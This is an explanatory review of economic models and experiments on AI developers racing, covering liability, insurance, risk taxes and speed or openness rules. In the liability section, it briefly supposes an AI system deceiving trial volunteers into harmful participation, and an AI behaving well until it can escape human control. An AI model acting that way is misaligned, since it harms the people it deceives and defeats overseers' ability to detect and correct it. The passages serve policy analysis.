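Whether rivals respond to restraint by slowing down depends on the payoffs. For small changes from an equal start, they slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize worth three times each one's business, so the two sides are exactly equal. If the prize were somewhat smaller, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

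Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to their university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. However, a company under pressure from investors may find it hard to make such a commitment credible.

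### When self-interested firms hold back

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and cannot react to their rivals. Real companies watch each other, which could make restraint easier, because a firm can slow down and then speed up again if its rival doesn't follow.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop permanently. Only further progress is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but carry a 3 percent risk of destroying the industry. A firm whose rival had already stopped would stop too. Each firm therefore knows that stopping will end the race, provided the other sees it stop at once. Under these conditions, there is no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm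 gains by departing) in which the firms develop the technology past the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit. Competing firms can still develop it further than a monopolist would.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, more slowly than the firms can. There is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

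Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 30 percent. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both instead keep to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, profits grow by 10 percent a year without any risk. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points to each firm's annual growth, which is worth the risk to the firms if the rate of disaster is below 10 percent a year.

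A leading firm whose rival will never slow down can drop to half speed and keep the industry safe until the rival catches up. This reduces the firm's growth from 50 percent to 25 percent, so it will slow down only if the rate of disaster is above 25 percent.

| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Result for the two firms |
|---|---|
| Below 10 percent a year | Racing is stable, and lasting restraint is not |
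| Between 10 and 25 percent | Racing and restraint are both stable |
| Above 25 percent | Restraint is stable, and racing is not |

If a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Between these cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game, in which both would prefer mutual restraint but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone.

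Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If safety research moved at 80 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 10 percent. A government that paid for safety research might therefore get firms to restrain themselves without a speed limit, as long as the firms agreed about the risk.

"Low" risk in this model means low compared with the firms' profits. Both firms race even when the risk of disaster is 8 percent a year, which amounts to a 55 percent chance within a decade. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and note that firms that also cared about losses to society would restrain themselves more readily. So at some levels of risk, the firms would race even though the public would want them to slow down.

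In other models, a high risk does not stop the race. In Tan's *The Suicide Region*, which models a race between the United States and China, this is because the shared ruin cancels out of each side's decision, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The models differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. It does if a firm's pause leads its rival to pause too, but not if the rival will carry on regardless, as in the earlier extinction example.

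Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* also identifies a case in which greater danger prolongs the race. If a technology remains dangerous after everyone has stopped improving it, a firm considers only how much the next step adds to the permanent risk. Suppose the next step adds two percentage points to the yearly risk and the firm discounts future profits by 5 percent a year. If the existing risk is 5 percent, the step must raise profits by more than 20 percent to be worth taking. If the existing risk is 35 percent, a gain of just over 5 percent is enough, because a firm that already expects to lose everything soon has less to lose from added risk.

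### Hidden progress and distrust

A rival may learn of a developer's breakthrough only months later, when the model is released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, represents this lag as a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which only the firm that built it knows how capable it is. A firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly can therefore race undetected. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm keeps the lead it gained.

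With the invented figures above and a disaster rate of 15 percent a year, the firms keep holding back if each learns of the other's progress within about 28 months. The limit is about 11 months at a rate of 12 percent, and about five months at 11 percent. Below 10 percent, openness can't sustain restraint, and above 25 percent the firms hold back even if they can't see each other's progress. Openness about unreleased models therefore matters most between 10 and 25 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, for instance from the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the delay in learning of a rival's progress.

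*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion when stopping is permanent. A firm that stops first falls behind its rival and remains in danger until the rival notices and stops as well. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs. If they learn quickly, they stop soon after the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, the delay arising because each would prefer the other to stop first.

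The effect of openness is less straightforward when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In their numerical example, racing is so dangerous that the industry has only a 37 percent chance of surviving each year of it, if one reads their rates as annual. Suppose each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. By their formulas:

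- If news of a stop takes three years on average to reach the rival, the firms may both stop at once or may both race forever.
- If it takes one year, they race forever in every equilibrium.
- If it takes three months, each becomes willing to stop first in some circumstances, and the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 56 percent.

Moderately fast news about whether a rival has stopped does harm here because it encourages each firm to wait. When two firms have agreed to stop on the same day, each can carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped, and faster confirmation makes waiting less dangerous for it. If both wait, neither stops. Very fast news helps because a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow almost immediately.

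An 8 percent chance is very little trust, and it can be enough to justify stopping only because racing is so dangerous in this example. A firm that stops safely alongside its rival does more than eight times as well as one that races forever. If racing were less dangerous, the firms would need more trust before stopping made sense.

### More firms, more speed

Two-firm models cannot show what happens when more companies join the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it does.

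Gan reached the same conclusion with a model in which each added developer brings its own computing power. Two developers spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three developers, the figures are 50 percent and 75 percent. Four developers spend 95 percent, which is all the computing power not used for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. In these calculations, an extra developer raises the risk only by changing how the others behave. If each developer also adds its own danger, individual developers may spend less on capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

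Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identified a critical number of firms above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An example with invented figures shows how this can be rational. Five equal firms compete for a prize worth $20 billion. There is a 60 percent chance that the race ends in a disaster costing each firm $10 billion, whether or not it took part. A firm that stays out expects to lose $6 billion. A firm that takes part also has an 8 percent chance of winning the prize, and that chance is worth $1.6 billion on average. It therefore expects to lose only $4.4 billion, so it joins even though it would prefer that the race had never started.

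This result implies that AI executives could believe their own warnings about catastrophe and still race, which weakens the common reply that they would stop building AI if they meant it. They would also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

The number of firms also affects what other policies do. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra computing power can lower the risk because some of it goes to safety, so limiting computing power could raise the risk. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would reverse the usual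 aims of competition policy.

### Rules on openness and rules on speed

These models lead to different advice about regulation. In Gan's model, requiring audits or more safety work does not reduce each developer's reward for speed, and he criticizes the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, for this reason. Suppose every developer had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Racing developers would respond by also raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

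In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all choose the same slow pace as under a common speed limit. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would make the danger arrive sooner for all of them, itself included. But delays in publishing would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the findings too, and anyone who would use them to make a virus.

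Fudenberg and Koh make a better case than Gan for a rule on openness. In their middle range of risk, firms that can see each other's progress may restrain themselves without any limit on speed. The models differ largely because Gan's developers fix their research share at the start, so learning more about a rival could not change what they do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and the threat of a response holds them back. Real developers can respond too, which suggests that Gan's model understates what openness about progress could achieve.

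But *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. With the invented figures, a developer that puts the rate of disaster at 5 percent a year will race, even if its rival puts it at 20 percent and would gladly slow down. Letting each inspect the other's models would settle that disagreement only if it changed the first developer's mind, whereas a limit on speed would bind both developers whatever they believed.

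A speed limit also depends on inspection, because a developer that broke it in secret would gain a lead. Either kind of rule therefore needs someone who can see developers' work before they release it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, if a developer is caught cheating, its rival starts racing too. That threat sustains restraint, but carrying it out raises the danger for everyone. A regulator could instead fine the cheat while the others kept to their pace.

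## Whether liability, taxes and insurance could do the work of regulation

A government could try to correct developers' incentives by making them pay for the harm they cause, without telling them how fast to go or which tests to run. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage it caused could choose the cheapest precautions itself, and no official would need to understand its models better than its engineers do.

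Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already does some of this. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a scenario in which researchers have a model write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. Their company might well have to pay, but normally only if it was negligent, that is, if it failed to take reasonable care.

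In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too narrow. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability if a user gets around the safeguards, even if releasing the model was a bad idea. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The developer would then pay for any foreseeable harm, however careful it had been.

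Strict liability can also stop releases that would benefit society. In an invented example, a release would earn the developer $2 billion, bring the public another $10 billion in benefits and cause $4 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $8 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel the release. Weil argues that liability would slow developers down only when the risks begin to rival the benefits. That is true only if developers can collect most of the benefits through their prices, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may not.

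### Shavell's four grounds

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability does better when injurers know more about the risk than officials do. It also usually costs less to run, because courts act only after somebody gets hurt, while inspectors must check everyone. Regulation does better when injurers cannot pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue them successfully.

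Frontier developers know more about their models than officials do, and a rule can quickly fall behind the technology. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives the example of a law that requires audits only for models above a certain size. Such a law would miss a smaller model of a newer design with the same dangerous abilities.

But a developer can know more than the government and still be wrong about the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that, under liability alone, the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Negligence law could also discourage developers from learning about dangers, because investigating and recording them creates evidence for future plaintiffs.

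Developers can also escape liability in many ways. If a thief uses AI to steal somebody's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. If she does, she has to prove which company's model was used and how that company's conduct led to the theft. American courts have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers should pay for mass shootings, and they could also disagree about whether AI developers should pay for misuse. Some harms give nobody a claim. For example, a voter cannot sue over AI-written propaganda that made an election less fair.

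Van der Merwe and colleagues note that even viable claims can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that most are settled, so other developers learn little from them about what the law requires.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, but this advantage is smaller for frontier AI. A government would have to inspect only a handful of frontier developers, compared with millions of drivers. Under liability, judges and juries would have to decide highly technical questions with the help of experts who often have close ties to the industry. But regulation has drawbacks beyond inspectors' salaries, including delays to models that would have done no harm.

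Shavell did not think a society had to choose between liability and regulation, and van der Merwe and colleagues recommend using both. Courts can adapt to new cases without waiting for a new rule, and lobbyists may find many courts harder to influence than one agency. If they had to pick one, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably pick regulation, partly because a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes.

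### A disaster larger than the company

Consider a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1,000 billion. By spending $3 billion on safety, the developer can cut that chance to 0.5 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

The precaution reduces society's expected loss by 0.5 percent of $1,000 billion, or $5 billion, which is more than its $3 billion cost. But the developer can lose only the $100 billion it has, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $0.5 billion, and it does not spend the $3 billion. This is true even if the courts hold it liable for every dollar of harm. The developer would have to be worth at least $600 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

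A loss of $1 trillion is plausible for this kind of disaster. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness, or companies' inability to pay the damages they owe, is not the industry's main problem. This surprised Trout, who had earlier argued the opposite. He considered a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers seem able to cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many of the startups probably could not. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if the disaster did not frighten off their investors.

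This is consistent with the example, because the loss there is fifty times larger than $20 billion. A company worth $100 billion can pay $20 billion in damages, so its interests match the victims' in a disaster of that size. But on Trout's figures, a loss of $1,000 billion could exceed the net assets of even the largest technology companies.

Net assets may understate what the owners stand to lose. Trout points out that the simple model ignores future profits, which a company also loses if it goes bankrupt. His figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that the company was seeking new investment at that valuation. Shareholders who would lose $1.4 trillion in a disaster have a good reason to spend $3 billion on preventing it. Victims might still collect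 very little, because most of that value is profit the company has not yet earned and probably never would after such a disaster.

So judgment-proofness becomes a weaker reason for carelessness as developers grow. But evidence from other industries suggests that it can be a serious problem where it exists. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of it, and found that compulsory insurance can help.

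### What full liability would leave out

Trout finds larger distortions elsewhere, above all in the race for market share. Liability may not correct this one. Suppose that the $3 billion precaution also delays a release and sends $10 billion of business to rivals. If the rivals' models are about as good, society loses little from the switch, just as it lost little when canal traffic moved to the railway. The precaution still saves society $5 billion at a cost of $3 billion. But even a developer that could pay for the whole disaster would skip the precaution, because it would save the same $5 billion at a private cost of $13 billion.

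Making the developer richer or the courts stricter would not change this result. A rule that delayed every developer equally could change it, because their market shares would stay about the same. Similarly, in Gan's model, developers competing for the prize went much faster than under a common rule, even when they took into account all the danger from their own research.

Trout identifies three other distortions. Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals can use the results. A disaster at one company could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident ruined nuclear power's, but a careless developer has little reason to consider its rivals' losses. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

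His evidence for ranking these above judgment-proofness is fairly thin. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash to cover accidents. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey suggests too little spending on safety, but it cannot show whether competition, overconfidence or something else is the cause.

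### Charging for near misses

A disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Weil's alternative is to make developers pay for the risk of such a disaster whenever a smaller accident reveals it.

In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate these victims. But the accident shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to cover the risk of that larger disaster.

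This could work in the earlier example. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, and the precaution halves the chance of both, the chance of a near miss falls from 10 to 5 percent. If each near miss costs the developer $90 billion in damages, the precaution saves it 5 percent of that, or $4.5 billion, on top of the $0.5 billion it saved before. The total is $5 billion, the same as society's saving, so the developer buys the precaution.

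With only two near misses per disaster, the precaution cuts the chance of a near miss from 2 to 1 percent. Even if the court took the developer's whole $100 billion after every near miss and every disaster, the precaution would save the developer an expected $1.5 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would refuse it. The precaution would break even at five near misses per disaster.

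Weil acknowledges this limit. He writes that if there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Using Trout's figure of $20 billion for that loss, the maximum would be $20 trillion, but it would fall to $200 billion if there were only ten warning shots per catastrophe.

Punishing near misses also helps prevent disasters only if both come from the same flaws. Weil notes that an AI system might behave well until it had a chance to break free of human control, leaving no small accident to punish. A developer might also find it cheaper to train away embarrassing small failures than to fix the flaw that could cause a disaster.

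Finally, a court would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about. If the deceptive trial system implied a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the right charge would be $1 billion. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $10 million. Weil wants technical researchers to develop ways to estimate these risks. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

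### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would instead make the rest of the industry pay whatever the liable developer could not. American states already require insurance companies to cover the policies of a failed insurer, and nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident through a common pool. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, as measured by factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

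Victims would receive more money, and developers would have a reason to watch each other. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools that make models safer. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law.

With five developers worth $100 billion each, the industry could pay $500 billion towards the $1,000 billion disaster. The $3 billion precaution would save the five developers 0.5 percent of that, or $2.5 billion, so they would still turn it down. But if the first developer were still worth $100 billion and the other four were worth $250 billion each, the industry could cover the whole loss. The precaution would then save the five developers $5 billion. The other four would receive $4.5 billion of that saving, so they would gain by paying the first developer to take the precaution.

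They would have to organise that payment, however. The developer running the risk would still save only $0.5 billion itself, because it can lose no more than its own $100 billion whether or not its rivals pay the rest. Each of the other four would also prefer the remaining three to pay. A group of four can often solve such a problem, but these four would also have to inspect a competitor's unreleased models without using what they learned.

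Developers may take more risks if their rivals share the cost. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the guilty company exhaust its own funds first. He admits that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, and suggests other thresholds, such as a fixed sum. He also argues that developers will watch their rivals more closely if they fear those rivals will become more reckless.

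The scheme depends on the underlying law, as Friedman says, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find the first developer liable. It also depends on the rivals still having money after the disaster. If an AI catastrophe made investors abandon the whole industry, the pool would shrink when victims needed it.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can turn a distant loss into a yearly premium for a company. An insurer that charges careless clients more gives them a reason to take care. It can also inspect clients, fund safety research or refuse coverage. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care because someone else will pay.

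Insurance can either improve safety or weaken it. According to Trout, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. But other insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, rewarded box-ticking or encouraged clients to hide information.

Insurance also adds little incentive to prevent very large disasters, because it is likely to cover only a small part of the losses. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $200 million if the chance of disaster is 1 percent and $100 million if it is 0.5 percent. In the judgment-proof example, adding this cover to the developer's own $100 billion would raise the developer's saving from the precaution from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion, still far less than $3 billion. Much larger policies are hard to imagine. Trout puts the spare funds of all American property and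 casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and the disaster in the example would use up almost all of that.

Insurers could fund safety research that many developers can use. If $300 million of research would halve the chance of disaster at all five developers, each would save only $100 million on its premium, so none would pay for the research alone. An insurer that covered all five would expect to save $500 million in claims, so it would fund the research.

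This helps explain why Trout recommends one specialised insurer for the few major developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. It would cover only catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies largely exclude. Developers could not meet the insurance requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but it did not fund his study.

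Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear by default, so the government would have to make the insurance compulsory. A developer that cannot pay for a disaster gains little by insuring against it, because the insurance would mainly protect other people. Regulation by insurance would therefore still need a rule that applies to every developer, but the insurer would decide many of the details instead of an agency. The insurer would have no control over criminals who misuse a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues also doubt that insurers could price such uncertain and unprecedented risks.

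Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers a risk-based premium for disasters that no insurer could cover. He recognises that this would really be a tax.

### Why a tax on expected harm is hard to set

An advantage of a tax based on expected harm is that the developer pays before a disaster, while it still has money. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study whether such a tax would work when the government and the developer disagree about the risk.

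In the model, a single developer can release an AI system to everybody at once or test it on a smaller group first. The harm to other people grows with the number of users. The developer is more optimistic than the government about that harm, and the government cannot observe exactly how much more.

Charging the developer for harm after it happens would work only if the developer and the government agreed on how much harm to expect. Suppose the developer earns $10 per user and expects each user to cause $5 of harm to other people, while the government expects $15. The developer expects to make $5 per user after paying for the harm, so it releases the system to everyone. By the government's estimate, society loses $5 per user.

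If the government charges a tax in advance, set at the government's own estimate of $15 per user, the developer would lose $5 per user on a general release, so it holds back from one. But it may still want to run a test, and the tax does not make it choose the right size for that test.

Suppose the test will show whether the harm is $3 or $27 per user. The government thinks these are equally likely. The developer expects $5 on average, so it puts the chance of the lower figure at about 92 percent. If the test shows $3, the tax falls to $3 and the developer can make $7 per user from a general release. If it shows $27, the tax rises to $27 and the developer withdraws the system.

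Each tester costs the developer $5, and the government estimates that each also costs society $5. But the developer is almost sure that the test will lead to a profitable release, while the government sees an even chance, so the developer values the test more. If doubling the chance of a clear answer takes four times as many testers, the model's formula implies that the developer will use about 3.4 times as many as the government wants.

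A tax of about $19 per tester would reduce this optimistic developer's test to the right size. A developer that shared the government's worries should pay only $15. The government cannot tell the two apart, so the optimistic developer would pretend to be worried and pay the lower rate. A single rate would be too low for some developers and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule that limits numbers instead of setting a price:

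1. Before release, the government estimates the harm. If it is low enough, the developer may release the system to everyone. Otherwise, the government limits how many people can take part in a test.
2. After the test, the government uses the results to decide whether to allow a general release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

The rule works even if the government does not know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the government, so none wants a smaller test than the government does, and all of them test on the full number allowed. The rule also works if developers cannot pay more than they earn from sales, although Guerreiro and colleagues checked this only when everyone agrees about the risk.

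The result applies only to a tax that charges the same amount for each user, so it doesn't show that taxes cannot work. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that ran a test of the wrong size would work as well as the rule, but such a tax is close to being a rule itself.

How well the two-stage rule works also depends on how accurate the government's estimate is. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the government's beliefs, so if an overly fearful government blocked useful systems, that would be a success in their model. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out what happens when a test gives a rival time to get ahead.

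In the model, a test is useful because the developer can stop the harm by withdrawing the system. Guerreiro and colleagues give Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example, and Anthropic could still withdraw access after that release. A developer that publishes a system's weights cannot take them back, and for a release that nobody can reverse, the best policy in the model is to allow or forbid it at the start. The model also assumes that a small test does little harm, which would be false if a single tester could use the system to make a virus.

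### What business customers will pay for

AI companies have a reason to invest in some safety even without liability or taxes, because customers will pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the supplier can charge the agency more for a safer model. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even though, in the main version of the economic model, it pays no damages and suffers no harm to its own reputation.

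The supplier may still invest too little. If extra safety training costs it $6 million and saves the agencies $10 million, everyone could gain. But the supplier has to choose its training before it negotiates its fees. It will do the training if it expects to get 70 percent of the saving, or $7 million, but not if it expects to get half, or $5 million. Competition between the agencies, by contrast, generally makes them spend more on their own safety training than would be best for their combined profits, since each hopes to take customers from the others.

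In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases investment. Very strict standards also reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy states that the model covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. These errors, such as abusive language or unqualified advice, cost the business using the AI money, and developers can reduce them with more training data. Trout expects competition to help with the same kind of fault. A company that stopped its chatbot from making things up would win customers, but one that reduced a small chance of catastrophe might win none. A travel agency, for example, will pay extra for a chatbot that understands refunds, but has almost no reason to do so for one that is less likely to help a stranger start an epidemic, because the epidemic would harm the agency just as much if the stranger had used a different chatbot.

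## Laboratory experiments on racing and shared risk

In models of developers racing, each firm works out its best move and expects its rivals to do the same. Experiments record what people do in similar situations with real money at stake. One recent experiment is a small technology race. Older experiments don't include a race, but they are closer to the problem of a loss that everybody shares.

### A race for two pounds

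Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed with one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by one step, and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points whatever the rival chose, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

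The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner, unlike the companies behind it, risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the condition. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner that had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

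The table gives a company's average earnings, in points, if both companies stick to one choice for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

In the 10 percent condition there is no collective action problem, because the two companies earn slightly more if both race. In the other two conditions, both do better if both stay Safe. These conditions look like an assurance game if the only alternative to staying Safe is racing flat out, because racing flat out against a Safe rival doesn't earn a company more. But a company can also play Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. Even in the 90 percent condition, that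 move has only a 10 percent chance of causing a setback, and it raises the company's average earnings from about 59 points to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han based their main regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting any data, they registered their predictions that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that each person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Both predictions failed. People played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both conditions, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. A winner who played Unsafe that often in the 90 percent condition had roughly an even chance of earning nothing from the race.

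This fits poorly with models in which firms hold back once the danger is high enough. Unsafe play did rise to 64 percent in the 10 percent condition, so people may respond to risk when the contrast is large. But the researchers added that condition later, and it drew different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer statistically significant once the regressions control for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

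### Copying a rival

The researchers chose the analyses behind the study's positive findings after seeing these results, so the findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simpler regression, the coefficient on the opponent's last move is 0.863, an odds ratio of about 2.4. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the opponent played Unsafe.

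The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. In a regression that lets the effect vary with the participant's own last move and position, the coefficient is 0.640 for someone who has just played Safe, an odds ratio of about 1.9. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs that often played Unsafe throughout.

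The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step a participant was behind multiplied their odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression omits the participant's first-round choice. It also applies only after a round in which both companies played Safe. After a round in which only the participant played Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to play Unsafe again.

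Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much risk people would have taken without one. That would require a comparison group racing against the clock. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and warn against interpreting their coefficients as causal effects.

The experiment's most important limit for the collective action argument is that the risk fell only on the player who took it. After a setback, the winner lost their own earnings, the rival kept theirs, and nobody outside the game lost anything. The experiment therefore tests competitive pressure but includes no externality. People who took this much risk with their own £2 might take even more with other people's money, or shame might hold them back.

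### Losing together

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied a loss that falls on a whole group. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the condition.

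If every player pays a fair share of the target, €20, each is certain to keep the remaining €20. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to end up with €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Players clearly gain by reaching the target only in the 90 percent condition, so failure is most significant there.

Even in the 90 percent condition, only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reran it. People paid in more when the risk was high, but groups often missed the target by a small margin, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes as the worst possible result. A group that stops at €118 has paid almost enough to remove the risk but still faces it, so each member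 can expect to keep about €2, less than if they had all paid nothing.

Half of the groups failed even though all six players in each group faced the same loss, knew its probability and knew exactly what it would cost to prevent. This counts against the view that developers will deal with a danger if they share it. The other half succeeded, though, with no one to compel them.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which players had to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Cooperation was almost assured when players knew where the threshold was, even if they didn't know how bad crossing it would be, but it collapsed when they were unsure of the location. AI developers don't know where their own threshold is.

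The game of Milinski and colleagues can illustrate why. Suppose the risk is 90 percent, a player has about €20 left and the fund is €4 short of a known target. Paying the €4 saves the player €18 on average, so it is clearly worth paying. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €140. Within that range, another €4 raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points. It is worth €1.80 to the player who pays it and €10.80 to the six players together, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

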